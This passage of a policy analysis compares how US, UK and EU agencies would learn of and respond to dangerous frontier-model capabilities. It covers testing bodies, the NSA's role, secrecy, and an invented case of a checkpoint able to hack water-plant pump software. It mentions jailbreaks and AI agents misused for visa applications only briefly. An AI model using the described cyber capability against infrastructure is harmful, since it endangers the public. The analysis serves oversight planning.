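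| CISA, in the Department of Homeland Security | Co-leads the benchmark | Prepares civilian agencies and infrastructure for cyberattacks | Civilian federal agencies must follow its directives |
| Energy Department laboratories | Can host classified tests | Support work on secure computing capacity | Nothing |
| White House offices | Advise on the benchmark | Coordinate policy between agencies | Nothing directly, but they advise the president |
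| Commerce's export control bureau | None | None | Can restrict foreign access to a model |
| Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission | None | Justice advises on legislation | Can demand records and sue; Justice can also prosecute |

The offices that test models have no power over developers, but the government may still be able to act if they quickly pass their results to the offices that have some power but don't test. Existing laws can also reach further than the voluntary framework suggests. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model. Export controls don't forbid a domestic release, but a company that couldn't tell foreign users from American ones might have to withhold the model from everyone.

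The government would need an act of Congress to gain general power over developers. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from July, would provide for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier models.

Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, part of the annual defence law, required the Pentagon to set up a planning body, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, by 1 April 2026. Its members include the deputy secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-ranking officers of the armed services. Officials this senior can change a budget or a war plan, but they will need others to explain what a test result means.

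### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force has a wider remit and a weaker legal basis. President Trump announced it on social media on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Hindustan Times adds Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, and two external participants, former AI czar David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The leaders report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

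Accounts differ on where the Force came from. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* says an executive order of 29 September directed its creation. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes that order as replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* adds that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term. Either way, a president can dissolve the Force without asking Congress. Representative Lori Trahan criticised it for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

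The due date of the Force's report is also slightly uncertain. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. But the Force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October, and Stan (2026) says in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the 120 days began then. That would make the report due on 12 February.

The White House has released few details of the Force's powers, so the best evidence is newspaper reports based on a copy of the charter. The Force is to examine risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services, the water supply and biosecurity. Cybernews reports that it will review how the government learns of breaches and hacks, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. According to UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force*, it may also consider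 automated alerts and a legal duty for laboratories to notify the government.

These reports describe no independent right for the Force to see a model, a checkpoint or a company's records. It can invite developers to talk, and can ask the Pentagon, the Justice Department, Homeland Security and the Federal Trade Commission for help. It may help that Clayton is also the director of national intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Otherwise, the Force depends on information that agencies share and companies volunteer.

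Michael is to build a reporting system that should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other issues. Unless "other issues" is read broadly, this list covers only things that have already gone wrong, so a company could report all of them without disclosing that a model in training had become much better at designing viruses.

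Some companies may also hesitate to confide in Michael because of his part in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Justice Department's involvement could make them even more cautious. On 5 November the department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes as its principal point of contact with Clayton's group. The task force also organises the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, so a developer's lawyers will want to know whether a warning sent to Michael could reach prosecutors.

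American aviation has dealt with a similar problem by having pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally doesn't use the reports to punish anyone, although the arrangement doesn't cover accidents or crimes. With so few frontier developers, removing names wouldn't hide much, so an AI version would depend mostly on the promise not to use reports for punishment.

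The Force has had some effect without special access or new laws. According to MeriTalk, Clayton says that after the visa applications became known, officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems and to prevent a repeat. Companies that have just signed an accord with the president have good reason to listen. But a planner would have wanted to know about the applications in May, when the agents began submitting them.

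The first meeting produced little that a planner could use. The Force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, and according to the White House, it discussed no new laws or rules. If the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology writes the report, its authors could include Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most frontier developers.

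### An intelligence agency or a civilian tester

The June order lets the NSA decide which models count as covered and leaves NIST, CAISI's parent agency, with an advisory role. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). OpenAI and others have argued that a civilian agency should run the evaluations.

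The NSA is a strong candidate to test models' cyber capabilities. Horizon says it has one of the government's strongest groups of technical cyber experts. Its staff know how foreign hackers work and can compare a model's attacks with methods that a civilian tester may not know. The agency also helps to secure classified and military networks, so some of the people who need its findings are already close at hand.

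The difficulty is that the NSA also attacks computer systems. Its director leads US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in cyberspace. A model that finds unknown software flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. The NSA exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before its tool for doing so leaked. In 2017 the WannaCry attack used the leaked tool and disrupted hospitals across Britain. An agency that learned of a similar flaw from an unreleased model would again have to choose between warning the public and keeping the flaw secret in order to exploit it.

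The order, as published by the White House, addresses part of this problem by making the government's access to a covered model subject to requirements on "use" as well as confidentiality. Those requirements could forbid the NSA's own hackers from using the model, but the framework that would contain them is secret, so customers and foreign governments can't check whether they do.

Most of the companies' researchers have no security clearance, so they may not know that the model they are training has crossed the classified threshold.

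A civilian body can publish more and work more easily with universities and foreign testers, and it has no attacks of its own to protect. CAISI's remit is also broader, since the NSA's designation depends only on cyber capabilities. But CAISI has stopped publishing its findings and now reports informally to the White House, so its advantage in openness is smaller than it was in early 2026.

The Energy Department's laboratories are a third possibility. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia have classified facilities and deep knowledge of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, named the department as one place where such risks could be evaluated.

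Dividing the tests by subject makes more sense than giving them all to one agency. The NSA could run the hacking tests and the laboratories the weapons tests, while CAISI dealt with the companies and combined the results. NSA and CAISI staff reportedly already work together on evaluations. The arrangement wouldn't help planners if each tester kept its results to itself, so CAISI would need a written right to receive them.

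### Staff, methods and secrecy

The think tank CNAS (2025) found that technical expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was trying to catch up. CAISI's $10 million budget and the loss of about a third of CISA's staff support this. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly led much of the drafting of the June order, has a few dozen staff and had recently lost some who worked on AI. The NSA's budget is classified, so outsiders can't tell how many people it has assigned to AI models.

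Kupor can help. NSPM-11 directs his office to create a reserve of vetted outside experts, and the June order directs it to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists. A reserve would be useful in an emergency, when an agency may need twenty specialists for a month. But many of its members would probably have jobs or shares in the industry, which brings back the problem of divided loyalty.

Good staff would still lack agreed methods for evaluating models. An Institute for Security and Technology (2026) critique of OpenAI's plan for federal regulation says there are no agreed ways to evaluate loss of control or recursive self-improvement, or even cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. Two competent teams could therefore interpret the same test result differently, and an official under pressure could choose the more convenient interpretation.

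Secrecy then limits who can act on a finding, as it did for the staff planning the invasion of Japan. The manager of a rural water utility is unlikely to have a security clearance. Intelligence agencies routinely handle this problem with tearline reports, in which the part below a marked line leaves out sources and methods so that more people can read it. Writing one about a model's finding takes some care, because a description of the flaw may be enough for an attacker to exploit it. Often the warning could just tell utilities which software to update and by when.

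Information sharing can fail even between people with clearances, as it has in Clayton's own office. Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump* (2026), which reproduces part of a news article based largely on unnamed officials, says the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with an analytical group in that office in 2025 and resumed work on some of them only in recent months. The CIA says it participates fully. The dispute began before Clayton took over in August and had nothing to do with AI, but a planning body led from that office may inherit the damaged relationship.

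### Britain and the European Union

Testers have a shorter route to ministers in Britain. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its findings can reach the technology secretary without leaving the department. In 2025 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. The institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff.

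Britain also keeps civilian testing separate from intelligence without losing access to the expertise. UK AISI is outside the signals intelligence agency GCHQ but can consult GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises companies and public services on cyber defence.

In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to serious risks with security implications. Ministers are entitled to set priorities, but testers who work for them may find it harder to pursue a risk that ministers have lost interest in. UK AISI also cannot make a developer provide a model, and most of the developers whose models it tests are American.

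The European Union's AI Office receives reports and enforces the law. The Commission counted more than 125 staff there in 2025, though many of them work on other matters, such as promoting the use of AI. A panel of independent scientists can send the office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. The system is weakest at planning, because national security remains the responsibility of each member state. The officials who can demand information from a developer therefore aren't the ones who would prepare a country's hospitals or power stations.

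### One invented finding in three systems

In this invented case, a large American developer has signed every voluntary agreement on offer and is training a model with more than 10^26 operations. On 1 March the developer's staff discover that a checkpoint can, without help, break into the software that runs pumps at water treatment plants. The model has stayed in its sandbox and harmed nobody. The company plans to give it to trusted partners on 30 May and release it to the public in the United States, Britain and the EU on 29 June.

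#### United States

No federal official has a right to know about the discovery on 1 March. It is not a critical safety incident under California's law, although the company might mention it to a state office in its next summary of internal-use risks. The company could ask the NSA that day whether the model was covered, or send the checkpoint to CAISI. If it waited and then used the full 30 days the June order allows, the government would get the model on 30 April, 60 days after the discovery.

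Suppose the NSA takes 10 days to confirm the finding and 5 more to decide what it can tell people without clearances. It would then be 15 May, 15 days before the trusted partners get the model and 45 days before the public does. The Treasury's clearinghouse could use that time to coordinate a patch, and CISA could warn utilities.

CISA can order federal agencies to install a software patch, but it can't order a town's water company to do so. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to make states check the cybersecurity of water systems, but withdrew the rule after states and industry groups challenged it in court. Even a timely and accurate warning might therefore leave many water systems unprotected.

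Clayton could learn of the finding from the NSA and take it to the president, who could press the company to delay. If the company refused, export controls might limit foreign access. The Defense Production Act would be a last resort, and the company would probably challenge its use.

#### United Kingdom

UK AISI would learn of the finding when the developer chose to share the model, perhaps also on 30 April. Its testers could tell the technology secretary and the National Cyber Security Centre as soon as they had confirmed it. Ministers could not stop the release. They would have more power over the water companies, because 2018 regulations let officials inspect large suppliers and order them to fix weak security.

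#### European Union

The AI Office would already know that the model existed, because the developer had to notify it about the computing threshold. It might not learn about the pumps until it received the developer's model report, which the Code of Practice requires before the European release on 29 June. Officials could ask sooner, but the developer might answer that the law mostly exempts research on unreleased models. After the release, the Commission could evaluate the model and, under Article 93 of the AI Act, require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. National authorities would have to deal with the water companies.

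| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns first | NSA or CAISI | UK AISI | AI Office |
| When | 30 April if the company uses the full 30 days; earlier only if it volunteers | Whenever the company chooses | By 29 June |
| Who can make water companies prepare | CISA can only warn them, and other federal powers are weak | The water security regulator | National authorities |
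| Who can stop or reverse the public release | Nobody with a clear power to do so | Nobody with a clear power to do so | The Commission, within the EU and mainly after release |

The British and American governments would probably have more time to prepare if the company cooperated. The EU would have more power over the company, but might learn of the danger only shortly before the release.

If the checkpoint could instead help to design a dangerous virus, the NSA's designation would not apply, and the developer could not use the 30-day window. CAISI could still test the model under its own agreement and bring in specialists from the Energy Department's laboratories. But there is no patch for a virus, and making DNA suppliers screen their orders or stockpiling treatments can take many months. Any weeks when only the company knew of the capability would therefore matter far more than in the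 case of the pumps.
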